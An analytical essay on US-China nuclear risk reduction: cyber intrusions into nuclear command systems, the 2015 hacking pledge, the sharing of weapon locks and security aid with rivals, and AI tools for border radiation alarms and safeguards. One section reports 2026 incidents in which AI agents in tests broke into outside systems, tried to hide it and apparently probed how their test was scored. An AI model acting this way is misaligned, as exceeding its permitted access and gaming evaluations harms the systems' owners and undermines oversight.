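### Spying and preparing an attack

Cyber operations are even harder to interpret than strikes on radars. Spying on a network and shutting it down both require getting in, staying hidden and learning how the network works. An operator who gained access to spy may later be ordered to do damage. Acton and colleagues add that technicians could mistake code for a weapon when it was written only to collect intelligence.

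Investigators sometimes infer the purpose of an intrusion from its target. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American power, water and transport companies. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption in a future crisis, partly because these networks held little worth spying on. China denied responsibility. This reasoning would not work for a missile-warning network, which is valuable to both spies and saboteurs.

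Discovering an intruder in a warning system can do harm even if the intruder damages nothing. Technicians might disconnect part of the system to clean it, leaving leaders with less information. Leaders could plan for the gap in peacetime, but in a crisis they might think the intruder had meant to blind them, and they would have little time to check.

Chinese experts worry that AI-enabled cyber and conventional weapons threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. American and Chinese specialists, including a professor at China's National Defense University, wrote a study of cyber operations and nuclear command that the Carnegie Endowment published in 2021. Neither government has publicly promised to keep its spies out of the other's nuclear command system.

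### The September 2026 proposals

Melanie Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao set out narrower promises in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. Sisson proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system or strategically important infrastructure. She argued that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

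Jiang proposed red lines that would forbid AI from autonomously deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He sought a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the two governments could otherwise use the term for very different levels of autonomy. AsiaOne reported that he was particularly concerned that one country's automated defences might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

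Neither proposal bans all attacks on nuclear command systems. Under Sisson's rule, a general could still order an AI-enabled attack on a Chinese warning network, and Jiang's red line applies only to attacks that a machine carries out autonomously. Both would also need a rule for spying. An AI agent that entered a command network only to collect information might not count as attacking it, but the intrusion would look much like an attack to the defenders.

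### Intrusions that nobody ordered

Events in 2026 made Sisson's concern about malfunctions much less hypothetical. The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face in July were taking part in a safety exercise, and no government had sent them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed the same month that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. According to VOA, Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

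These incidents show that an intrusion can be skilful and persistent, and even include attempts to hide it, without a spy agency behind it. Investigators could once treat such behaviour as good evidence that a person had chosen the target, but now they must also consider whether a test has gone wrong. None of the systems involved is known to have been part of a nuclear network, which should be much better protected, so the incidents do not show that an agent could get into one.

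This makes quick retaliation riskier, but it also makes a false accident report sent over the planned AI incident channel more believable than it would have been a year earlier.

A promise that only humans may start attacks cannot by itself prevent an accident, since an agent that escapes from a test has already gone beyond what its operators allowed. The India-Pakistan agreement has a similar weakness, because it bans actions "aimed at" causing damage, which would not cover an accidental intrusion. Governments would need to add a duty to keep agents under control and to stop any that escape. They would also have to impose that duty on private companies, which ran the tests in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

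### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

The United States and China have already tried to limit one kind of hacking. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. Washington had been threatening sanctions, so Beijing had a strong reason to offer something before Xi's state visit.

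FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years, but the decline had begun about a year before the pledge. China was reorganising its armed forces at the time, and the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014. Some of the work may also have passed from the army to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it had detected Chinese attempts to hack American firms within weeks of the pledge.

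By late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official had said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed. China denied breaking it. The evidence is consistent with a real but temporary reduction, and the pledge may have contributed to it along with the threat of sanctions.

Part of the dispute was about purpose, because the 2015 promise covered only theft for commercial advantage, and a hacker who copies the design of an aircraft engine may be working for an air force, a manufacturer or both. A ban on entering nuclear command systems would be clearer, because it would depend on the target. But evidence of a violation would be harder to obtain. In 2015 private companies could investigate attacks on their customers and publish what they found. A military that discovered an intruder in its warning system would probably keep the discovery secret, and might not complain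 to the other government for fear of revealing how it had found out.

### Attacks on nuclear sites in Ukraine and Iran

The general rules against attacking nuclear sites have been less successful than the India-Pakistan agreement. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on nuclear power stations if they could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. It makes an exception for stations whose electricity directly supports military operations, and it does not mention enrichment plants. The IAEA's members and the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, discussed a broader ban in the 1980s but did not agree on one.

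Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the 1977 rules. Russian forces nevertheless seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022 after a battle that set a training building on fire. Fighting has repeatedly cut the outside power that helps cool its reactors and spent fuel, once for about a month in 2025. In February 2025 a drone punched a hole in the shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied it.

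Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Their targets included the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the same two countries, had already sabotaged Natanz. None of the three countries is a party to the 1977 rules, and the attackers saw destroying the sites as a way to prevent an Iranian bomb.

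India and Pakistan can each retaliate against sites that the other values, whereas Iran had no nuclear weapons and little ability to respond in kind. That difference probably explains more than the wording of the agreements. The United States and China are more like India and Pakistan, because each could seriously damage the other's satellites and networks. But Acton and colleagues judged in 2018 that the United States, unlike China and Russia, was unlikely to fear losing its nuclear forces in a first strike. The United States would therefore gain less than China from a mutual promise and might give up more.

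### What the promise would cost

Military planners have good reasons to object to any promise not to attack command systems. An army that disables its enemy's communications may save many of its own soldiers. The United States also plans to limit damage to itself in a nuclear war by attacking the other side's nuclear forces, and a cyberattack that stopped a missile from launching would serve that purpose. According to Acton and colleagues, China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war. China may even prefer to keep its nuclear and conventional missiles mixed, because the danger of hitting nuclear missiles by mistake could deter an American attack.

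Secrecy is another obstacle. India and Pakistan can name an area of 100 square kilometres without revealing which building matters, but a government could hardly describe a protected computer network so loosely and still expect a rival to recognise it. A precise list would tell the rival's spies where to look. The two sides could instead protect functions, such as missile warning, but each attacker would then have to work out which networks perform them, and mistakes would be more likely.

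Still, an attacker could be harmed if a nuclear-armed enemy's command system fails. The enemy's leaders might launch early because they expect to lose control, or give local commanders more authority to fire. If they wanted to end the war, they might be unable to order their forces to stop. This argument is strongest against cutting communications between leaders and nuclear units, and weaker against disabling a radar that is helping to shoot down aircraft.

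Sisson's rule would be the smallest concession because it would rule out only attacks that no person has approved. Each government could still choose to attack, so the rule would reassure a rival less than a full ban. The two governments could go slightly further by promising not to enter each other's nuclear command systems in peacetime, but each would then have to give up intelligence that might warn it of a real attack.

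Acton and colleagues suggested that the United States and China consider a joint statement recognising the dangers of non-nuclear attacks on systems involved in nuclear command. They doubted that Washington, Beijing and Moscow could agree on much in 2018, and recommended that each begin by teaching its own leaders and war planners how such attacks might look to the other side. A planner could then choose a different target, or seek approval from someone senior enough to weigh the risk of nuclear escalation. These steps need no treaty, but a rival that doesn't know about them will keep planning for the worst.

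## Sharing nuclear safety and security technology with a rival

A government worried about theft at a rival's nuclear sites, or about an officer using a weapon without orders, can help the rival guard against both. A promise not to attack those sites does not reduce these risks. The United States has done this several times, most expensively in Russia, and has also refused when a rival asked. The help has ranged from a single idea to more than two billion dollars' worth of fences, sensors and training.

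| Case | What Washington shared | What the two sides kept back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon locks, Soviet Union, 1962 | The idea | Codes and circuits | A one-time disclosure |
| Weapon locks, China, 1982 and early 1990s | Nothing | The lock's design | American refusal |
| Nuclear sites in Russia, 1992–2014 | Money, equipment, training, joint science | Weapon designs; Russia's most sensitive buildings | Russian refusal during the Ukraine crisis |
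| Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–1999 | Training and demonstrations | Weapon designs; most of the science China wanted | The Cox Report, then a Chinese break in contacts |
| Beijing security centre, since 2016 | Equipment and training | Anything about weapons | Official work has stopped, but the centre still operates |

### The weapon lock

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch in a nuclear weapon. It breaks a circuit needed to arm the weapon and completes it only when someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters holds the code and sends it with the order to use the weapon, so a pilot, guard or thief who has only the weapon cannot set it off as designed. Later versions also disable the weapon after a few wrong entries, so a thief with five attempts at a six-digit code, for example, would have a one in 200,000 chance of guessing it.

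The locks came out of concern about American weapons in Europe. In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases and saw allied aircraft loaded with American bombs, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who was on the tour, pushed for a lock. Many officers disliked the idea because a faulty lock could leave them with useless weapons in a war. President John F. Kennedy still committed the government, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), to buying the devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them.

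In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, hoping Moscow would notice. The Cuban Missile Crisis had ended less than two months earlier, and Washington wanted Soviet commanders to have as little freedom to start a nuclear war as American ones. The public record does not show how much more American scientists told Soviet colleagues in private.

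McNaughton gave away very little, because knowing that a weapon has a coded lock doesn't reveal the code. Soviet engineers could also design a coded switch without American drawings once they saw why it was useful. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but nobody has shown that the American disclosure was the reason, and Soviet leaders had always been anxious to prevent officers acting alone from gaining control of nuclear weapons.

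### Refusals to China and Pakistan

In 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Western visitor to China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Chinese specialists there asked for help with PALs, according to Hecker (2026). Agnew passed the request on to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, took part in much of what he describes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.

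The legal argument against sharing nuclear weapon locks with China was weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the nuclear powers from transferring weapons, or control of them, to anyone, and from helping states without nuclear weapons build them. A lock is not a weapon, and China is one of the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises. The objection is stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power. American secrecy laws would have been a serious obstacle in either case.

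China asked about PALs again in the early 1990s. The Clinton administration refused, fearing that an explanation would reveal too much about American warheads. Since McNaughton's speech, designers had moved the locks deep inside the weapon so that a thief could not bypass them, which made it hard to explain how to install one without describing the parts around it. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a similar distinction between simple and complex safety devices. A rival can copy a simple one after merely hearing about it, but a complex one requires know-how that specialists pass on in person, and they must know each other well enough to do so without giving away secrets.

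Besides locks, China seemed to need safer weapon designs. By 1994 Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues had concluded that Chinese designers cared mainly about reliability and relied on strict handling rules for safety. The weapons apparently lacked "one-point safety", meaning that an accidental detonation at any single point in the conventional explosive will not produce a significant nuclear yield. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that make such a detonation unlikely. The Los Alamos team thought Russia might already have helped China with the locks, known as permissive action links (PALs).

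After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration considered offering PALs to Pakistan but decided against it. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the administration had instead spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, fences, detectors and training for the guards of Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistani officials did not let the Americans see where all the equipment went. They also feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Pakistan says it has developed its own codes instead.

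The United States had used a less intrusive method with France, an ally, in the 1970s. French scientists described what they were working on, and the Americans told them whether their approach was right. This "negative guidance" let the Americans help without handing over a design, but the French had to reveal their own work first, which a rival would be much less willing to do.

### Guarding Russia's uranium and plutonium

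Russia's problem in the 1990s was the theft of nuclear material, which sharing ideas could not solve. *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2015), from Deep Cuts, a group of American, Russian and German arms control specialists, describes how lack of money and poor management weakened security after the Soviet collapse. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The plant's bookkeeping allowed for some loss during processing, and he kept his thefts within that allowance.

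In late 1991 Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. Spending began in 1992 and grew into programmes under several departments. A tally from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, printed in the Foreign Service Journal (2007), listed more than 6,900 deactivated warheads, 30 destroyed nuclear submarines, 285 tonnes of weapons uranium diluted so that it could no longer fuel a bomb, and more than 4,000 weapons scientists moved to peaceful work. The programmes were only partly responsible for these results, because treaties already obliged Russia to give up many of its missiles, and American power companies bought the uranium as reactor fuel under a commercial deal.

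Cooperation between the American and Russian weapons laboratories began with physics. Hecker and other Americans visited their Russian counterparts in the closed cities of Sarov and Snezhinsk in 1992, and the two sides were soon running joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields. Hecker collected the participants' recollections in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016). Many of them thought the joint science had built the trust they needed to discuss how poorly Russia guarded its plutonium. The Russians also had long experience of their own and could take part as equals, which mattered to scientists whose salaries often arrived months late.

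From 1994 the laboratories worked on material protection, control and accounting. Protection means fences, cameras, guards and radiation detectors at the gates. Control limits who may handle the material, often by requiring two people to be present. Accounting means weighing and measuring the material often enough to notice when some is missing. A gate detector or tighter accounting might have caught Smirnov, but a fence would not have stopped him because he had permission to be in the building.

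The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed the work for two decades. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), the Energy Department had identified 332 buildings in Russia and other former Soviet states that needed security systems, and had finished installing them in 113 by February 2000. These were about a third of the buildings but held only about 7% of the material (50 of 650 tonnes), because most of them held small quantities.

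The largest stocks were often in places the Americans could not enter. Russian officials feared that visitors to the most sensitive sites would learn military secrets. GAO's *Security of Russia's Nuclear Material*, published a year later, concluded that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft but that hundreds of tonnes of material still lacked them. GAO also noted that the Energy Department had no way to check regularly that the systems it had installed were still working.

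GAO reported that by 2007 the Energy Department had spent about $1.3 billion on securing nuclear material sites in Russia and other countries. The Energy and Defense departments together had spent about $920 million more on 62 Russian warhead sites and on safer transport. GAO warned that the official count of secured buildings might be misleading, and that Russia might not maintain the equipment once American money ran out. In its next major review, in 2010, GAO still found delays and uneven progress.

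Nobody can say how many thefts this work prevented. Known thefts from Russian sites became much rarer after the mid-1990s, but Russia's economy and police were also recovering. Police in Georgia and Moldova were still seizing small amounts of highly enriched uranium in 2010 and 2011, some of which may have left Russian sites years earlier. Hecker told The Foreign Service Journal in 2007 that he ranked Russia fourth among the world's proliferation threats, after Pakistan, North Korea and reactors that run on highly enriched uranium.

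### The end of the Russian programme

Critics in Washington had long complained that American taxpayers were saving Russia money. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, recalled in a 2015 article for the Carnegie Endowment that Republicans wanted to curtail the programme in George W. Bush's first term because Russia was spending heavily on new nuclear weapons and could afford to dismantle the old ones itself. Congress cut the funding in 2002 and later restored it.

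Russia's recovery made the arrangement less attractive to Moscow too. When the agreement behind the Nunn-Lugar work expired in 2013, Russia phased out the projects with its defence ministry, according to the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. Work at civilian sites continued until December 2014. That month, Russian officials told the Americans that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, would accept no more help with security at its sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015), which cites a Boston Globe report.

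Russia had annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the United States had responded with sanctions. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told PRI (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer present their country as "a weak country that needs US help to manage its material". The Belfer Center recommended replacing the donor-recipient relationship with a dialogue between equals. Russia had accepted the old relationship through earlier quarrels over Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia, so pride alone does not explain the break. Another difference was that by 2014 Russia could pay for its own guards.

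The break in U.S.-Russian nuclear work left upgrades unfinished at eight Rosatom sites that held weapons-usable material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). In a later audit, GAO credited the programme with modern fences, cameras and accounting equipment at dozens of sites. Russian staff had generally improved at maintaining these systems by late 2014, according to a summary of the audit on the security news site HSToday. Americans have seen very little of the sites directly since then.

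### Los Alamos and the Chinese weapons laboratories

Contacts with China's weapons scientists began through academic physics. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years arranging visits in both directions. He arranged Agnew's trip to Lop Nur and another trip in 1990 for five Americans. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew three of the five worked on foreign intelligence. Yang's own links to the weapons programme became widely known only after his death in 2022.

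Hecker first went to China in March 1994. He found lax or non-existent security at a civilian nuclear institute in Beijing and feared that the weapons sites might be no better. In July the State Department approved an exchange between the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. In October he led a Los Alamos team to Mianyang, in Sichuan, the home of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. His hosts were candid on many subjects but did not tell him that the academy was carrying out a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

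The Chinese wanted to work with the Americans on lasers, shock waves, computing and weapon safety. Officials in Washington worried about espionage and about Chinese links to the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea, so they confined the exchange to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six agencies supervised the programme, which held five large workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 Americans and Chinese spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how detectors, cameras and accounting software could protect stored nuclear material.

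Under these limits, the exchange offered the weapons academy little of what it wanted. Its former head, Hu Side, told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Hecker complains that the American restrictions ended the close ties he had built with the weapons designers. The designers were interested in science that would help them maintain warheads without testing, and that interest was also the best reason for the restrictions.

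### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with documents containing detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead, and some about six other warheads. Three years later the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. The committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories and concluded in a classified report in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

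In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and the government dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. Prosecutors charged him with copying restricted data but never with giving it to China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him. The newspaper later published a long note admitting shortcomings in its coverage. Hecker nonetheless calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

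In 1999 a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. It agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up some of its work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no sign yet that the theft had changed the weapons China deployed. It recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts, because they might be useful for safety and for command and control.

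American agencies and Congress nevertheless discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government broke off relations with the laboratories. When both sides considered resuming in 2004, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese warhead research, asked for a letter stating that the earlier exchange had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American warhead agency, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and Washington never sent the letter. Hu explained to Hecker that the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists too, because their own friends and families believed their successes were stolen.

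China's weapons academy also began exchanges with Russia's weapons laboratories in 1992, and a 2020 letter from the academy's president shows that they were still going on. As far as Hecker can tell from Russian sources, those exchanges concentrated on science relevant to warheads, whereas the American programme had dealt with guarding nuclear material.

### The Beijing centre

Cooperation resumed with China's civilian nuclear agencies. Before the 2008 Olympics, the American laboratories helped improve protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security outside Beijing, and it opened on 18 March 2016. China built and runs it, and the United States supplied equipment and helped train its staff. The centre has laboratories, a place to test fences and sensors, and room to train about 2,000 people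 a year from China and other Asian countries.

This arrangement avoided several earlier problems. China paid for much of the centre and ran it on its own territory, so it looked less like a recipient of charity than Russia had. Trainers could explain how to search a vehicle or measure a container of uranium without entering a real Chinese store. But Americans cannot see how well the centre's graduates apply their training. Hecker says he does not know how much the weapons complex adopted, although he believes security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites because the civilian institutes passed on what they had learned.

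*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a less formal exchange that Stanford University kept up with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, which included work on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Chinese colleagues had at first told Hecker that such terrorism was not a problem in China. Many workshop participants belonged to the Beijing institute that does calculations for the weapons academy, so the university reached people whom the government laboratories could not.

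The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a Washington nonprofit that Nunn helped to found, says rivalry between the two countries has since derailed official work on nuclear security. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI held an unofficial dialogue at the centre with two Chinese organisations. Thorpe, also writing for NTI, thinks these meetings can still help the two countries manage risks and find common interests. It remains unclear whether such talks change what governments do.

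### Leaked secrets

There was spying on American warheads, but the evidence does not link it to the security exchange. The informant appeared in 1995, two years before the first joint projects, so his documents could not have come from those projects. However, Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s, and nobody can rule out that one of them learned something secret in conversation.

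Hecker's defence of the exchange also gives its critics an argument. He contends that China was less interested in particular designs than in how American laboratories tied computer codes to experiments, trained young scientists and kept good people. If he is right, China gained valuable knowledge that could not have been classified and that would stay useful after any stolen design was out of date. Most of it probably came through universities, published papers and Chinese scientists who returned from the United States, so ending a few workshops on physical security would not have stopped it.

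The United States learned a good deal in return. Agnew brought back rock samples from Lop Nur that Los Alamos could use to interpret seismic waves from Chinese tests. The visitors in 1990 and 1994 saw parts of China's weapons complex that no American had seen before. Russia refused to open its most sensitive buildings, which shows that the state receiving help also worries about leaks. It may have more to fear than the state giving it, because it has to show outsiders where its defences are weak.

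### A bolder rival

A government that can rely on the locks on its nuclear weapons may take more risks with them. Something like this happened in NATO, where permissive action links (PALs) made it easier to justify spreading American weapons across Europe. The number there rose to more than 7,000 by the early 1970s, mainly because NATO feared Soviet tanks, but Congress might have objected more strongly without the locks.

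For decades China is thought to have stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, a crude but effective defence against unauthorised use. Good locks would make it safer to keep the warheads mounted and ready, so American help with them might have encouraged a more dangerous posture. The United States refused to help, but China still built hundreds of new silos and has begun loading missiles into them. The refusal also left American officials knowing less than they might have about what prevents a Chinese crew from launching on its own.

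This objection applies mainly to devices on the weapons themselves, since a fence around a plutonium store does not make a missile more usable. Critics of the Russian programme had a different complaint, that Russia could spend the money it saved on fences on missiles. That depends on whether Russia would otherwise have bought the fences itself. In the mid-1990s it often failed to pay its guards, so American money probably bought security that Russia would have gone without. The complaint was much stronger by the time Russia broke off the work. The sums were modest, though, at roughly $160 million a year in the spending GAO counted up to 2007, some of which went to other countries.

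### From locks to AI

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the PAL precedent to argue that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. It also warns that helping China make its AI safer could advance Chinese capabilities. PALs avoided this problem because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

Methods that make AI reliable are harder to separate from methods that make it capable. Suppose American engineers found a way to stop image-recognition software from mistaking sunlit clouds for missile exhaust. China could use the method to prevent false alarms, but it might also help Chinese software find American ships through cloud and glare. In a civilian example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train software from human judgements of its behaviour, partly as a contribution to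 safety. Five years later the technique helped turn a language model into ChatGPT.

Some protections for AI are closer to the PAL. A military could build launch software that transmits an order only after a person enters a secret code. Engineers could explain the design to a rival in full, since modern encryption relies on published methods and secret keys. They could also describe a rule that two people must approve any change to the software. Neither measure would make the software better at finding targets.

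The United States and China share an interest in keeping powerful AI models from criminals, as countries do with plutonium. But the United States never wanted to steal Russia's plutonium, whereas American spies may well want to copy Chinese models. Better security for those models would keep American spies out too, and China would have to wonder whether American advice on computer security left a gap on purpose, much as Pakistan wondered about American locks for nuclear weapons.

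RAND suggests that discussing procedures for managing risk or reporting incidents may be safer than discussing technical matters. It also notes that experts who already know each other cooperate more easily later, as the PAL case showed. These two points are in tension, because officials who only compare procedures may never bring together the engineers who would have to solve technical problems in an emergency. That is why the Russian laboratories started with joint physics. An equivalent for AI might be joint work on problems whose solutions both countries would publish anyway, although the overlap between safety and capability is also hardest to avoid in such work.

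AI assistance would also go out of date faster than physical security equipment. GAO's auditors worried about whether Russian sites would maintain equipment designed to last for years, whereas developers replace AI models within months. A single briefing could convey a lasting idea, such as the need for a code, but help with testing a particular model would require repeated contact, which a political crisis could interrupt at any time.

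Hecker's failed attempt to revive the Chinese exchange suggests that, as a precaution, the two governments could write down at the start what each had approved, what it had handed over and what it expected to gain. General Qian asked for such an acknowledgement only after the accusations had spread, when no American official could risk signing it.

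## AI for guarding nuclear material and checking its use

Software now does part of the work of the gate detectors, cameras and ledgers that American engineers once installed in Russia. It sorts radiation alarms at borders, picks out the camera footage an inspector needs to see, searches satellite images for new buildings and monitors plant computers for intruders. A state that uses such a tool to stop thieves wants it to work, and its rivals usually do too. In safeguards, however, the IAEA has to allow for the possibility that the state itself is diverting material, in which case the site's owner may want the tool to fail.

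### Radiation alarms at borders

Trucks at many border crossings drive between tall panels called radiation portal monitors, which sound an alarm when radiation rises above the usual level. Harmless loads often set them off, because granite, tiles and some fertilisers are naturally radioactive. People who have just had certain medical scans can also set them off, because they stay radioactive for a while. After each alarm, an officer must scan the vehicle again before letting it go.

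American ports reduced these alarms without modern AI. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016), analysts adjusted each monitor to the cargo that usually passed through it. Alarms fell by an average of 78% at seaports and 44% at land crossings. This prevented more than 230,000 alarms a year and saved more than 57,000 hours of work, about 15 minutes per alarm.

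In 2016, officials promised replacement monitors that would cut nuisance alarms by up to 99%, according to the trade site HazMat Nation. But GAO's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022) found that the replacements under test produced more of these alarms than the old monitors. The government later dropped the second phase of the purchase.

Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from large numbers of examples, might do better at identifying what set off an alarm. Radioactive substances emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the number of rays detected at each energy, called a spectrum, helps identify the substance. In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) tested three networks on simulated readings from a detector driven through a city. They turned the readings into images,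 with each row showing the spectrum for a short interval. The networks processed several rows together and gave a probability for each of 24 kinds of source and for ordinary background radiation. The table compares the best network with an older method that matches spectra to templates of known sources.

| False alarms allowed | Sources the network identified correctly | Sources the template method identified correctly |
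|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one an hour | 29.5% | 26.3% |
| Fewer than one in four hours | 17.4% | 22.3% |
| Fewer than one in eight hours | 13.9% | 20.3% |

The percentages are low partly because the designers of the simulation made the sources hard to find. With the loosest limit on false alarms, the network was clearly better at identifying nuclear materials such as uranium and plutonium (31% against 21%). Its overall advantage disappeared under tighter limits, which are more realistic. In a city with 20 search vehicles on eight-hour shifts, one false alarm per vehicle every hour could mean 160 a day, compared with 20 a day at one per vehicle every eight hours.

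The IAEA-funded study *Nuclide identification of radioactive sources from gamma spectra using artificial neural networks* (Barradas, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) used real measurements from a well-worn detector to imitate the readings that officers get in the field. The team had too few measurements to train a network, so they blended 27 of them into 50,000 artificial spectra covering ten radioactive substances. They then tested the network on 70 real spectra from mixtures. Across these spectra, it missed 30 of the 187 substances present and reported 11 that were absent, while a standard automatic program missed 34. The team judged that in 25 of the network's 30 misses the signal was too faint for any software to find. None of the ten substances was uranium or plutonium, so the test does not show how well the network would identify the materials that matter most for a bomb.

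### One smuggler among a million vehicles

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when smuggling is rare. Suppose one vehicle in a million carries illicit material, and a detector flags 99% of such vehicles and 0.1% of the others. Among a million vehicles, it will almost certainly flag the smuggler, but it will also flag about 1,000 innocent drivers. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will therefore lead to illicit material.

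Bayes' rule, applied earlier to a rival's friendly gesture, also shows how much those odds would improve with fewer false alarms and the same 99% catch rate.

| Harmless vehicles stopped | False alarms per million vehicles | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | About 1% |
| 0.0001% | About 1 | About 50% |

Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the last column, because almost all the alarms come from harmless vehicles. Software that eliminated 90% of the false alarms would still leave about 100 for each real one. It would still be worth having, because at 15 minutes an alarm, it would cut the time officers spend on false alarms from 250 hours per million vehicles to 25. American ports alone scan more than 100 million vehicles a year.

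A second check helps more than a slightly better first one if it measures something different. Suppose officers identify the radioactive substance and compare it with the cargo papers. If this clears 99% of the harmless vehicles that set off the first alarm, the 1,000 false alarms fall to ten. If the first check catches 99% of smugglers and the second recognises 95% of those, together they catch about 94% (0.99 × 0.95). But the second check adds little if the same load of tiles causes a false alarm in both.

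Officers who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. Barradas and colleagues warn that staff who lose confidence in a system might no longer follow up on its reports. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which an officer trusts the machine too readily. A border post could have both problems if its software clears most vehicles and stops a few.

### Cameras and satellites

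The IAEA's workload is large and growing. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said it could not hire 50 more inspectors each time a new reactor started up (NDTV's *Nuclear Plants Were Hacked, Working To Prevent It*).

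Cameras record what happens at a site between inspections, and someone has to review the recordings. Older motion-detection software flags any change in the image, including passing workers and shifts in light. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise particular events, such as the transfer of a container of used reactor fuel from a cooling pond to dry storage, and in tests the networks did much better than motion detection.

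The European Union's nuclear inspectors, who work under the Euratom treaty, are now introducing an AI tool that marks periods in which important activities may have occurred. The inspectors teach it which activities matter. The Joint Research Centre, the EU research service that built the tool, says in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that it can reduce the events for close review from 700 in six months to 11 and still spot everything that matters. The centre describes lengthy testing with the inspectors but gives no figure for missed events.

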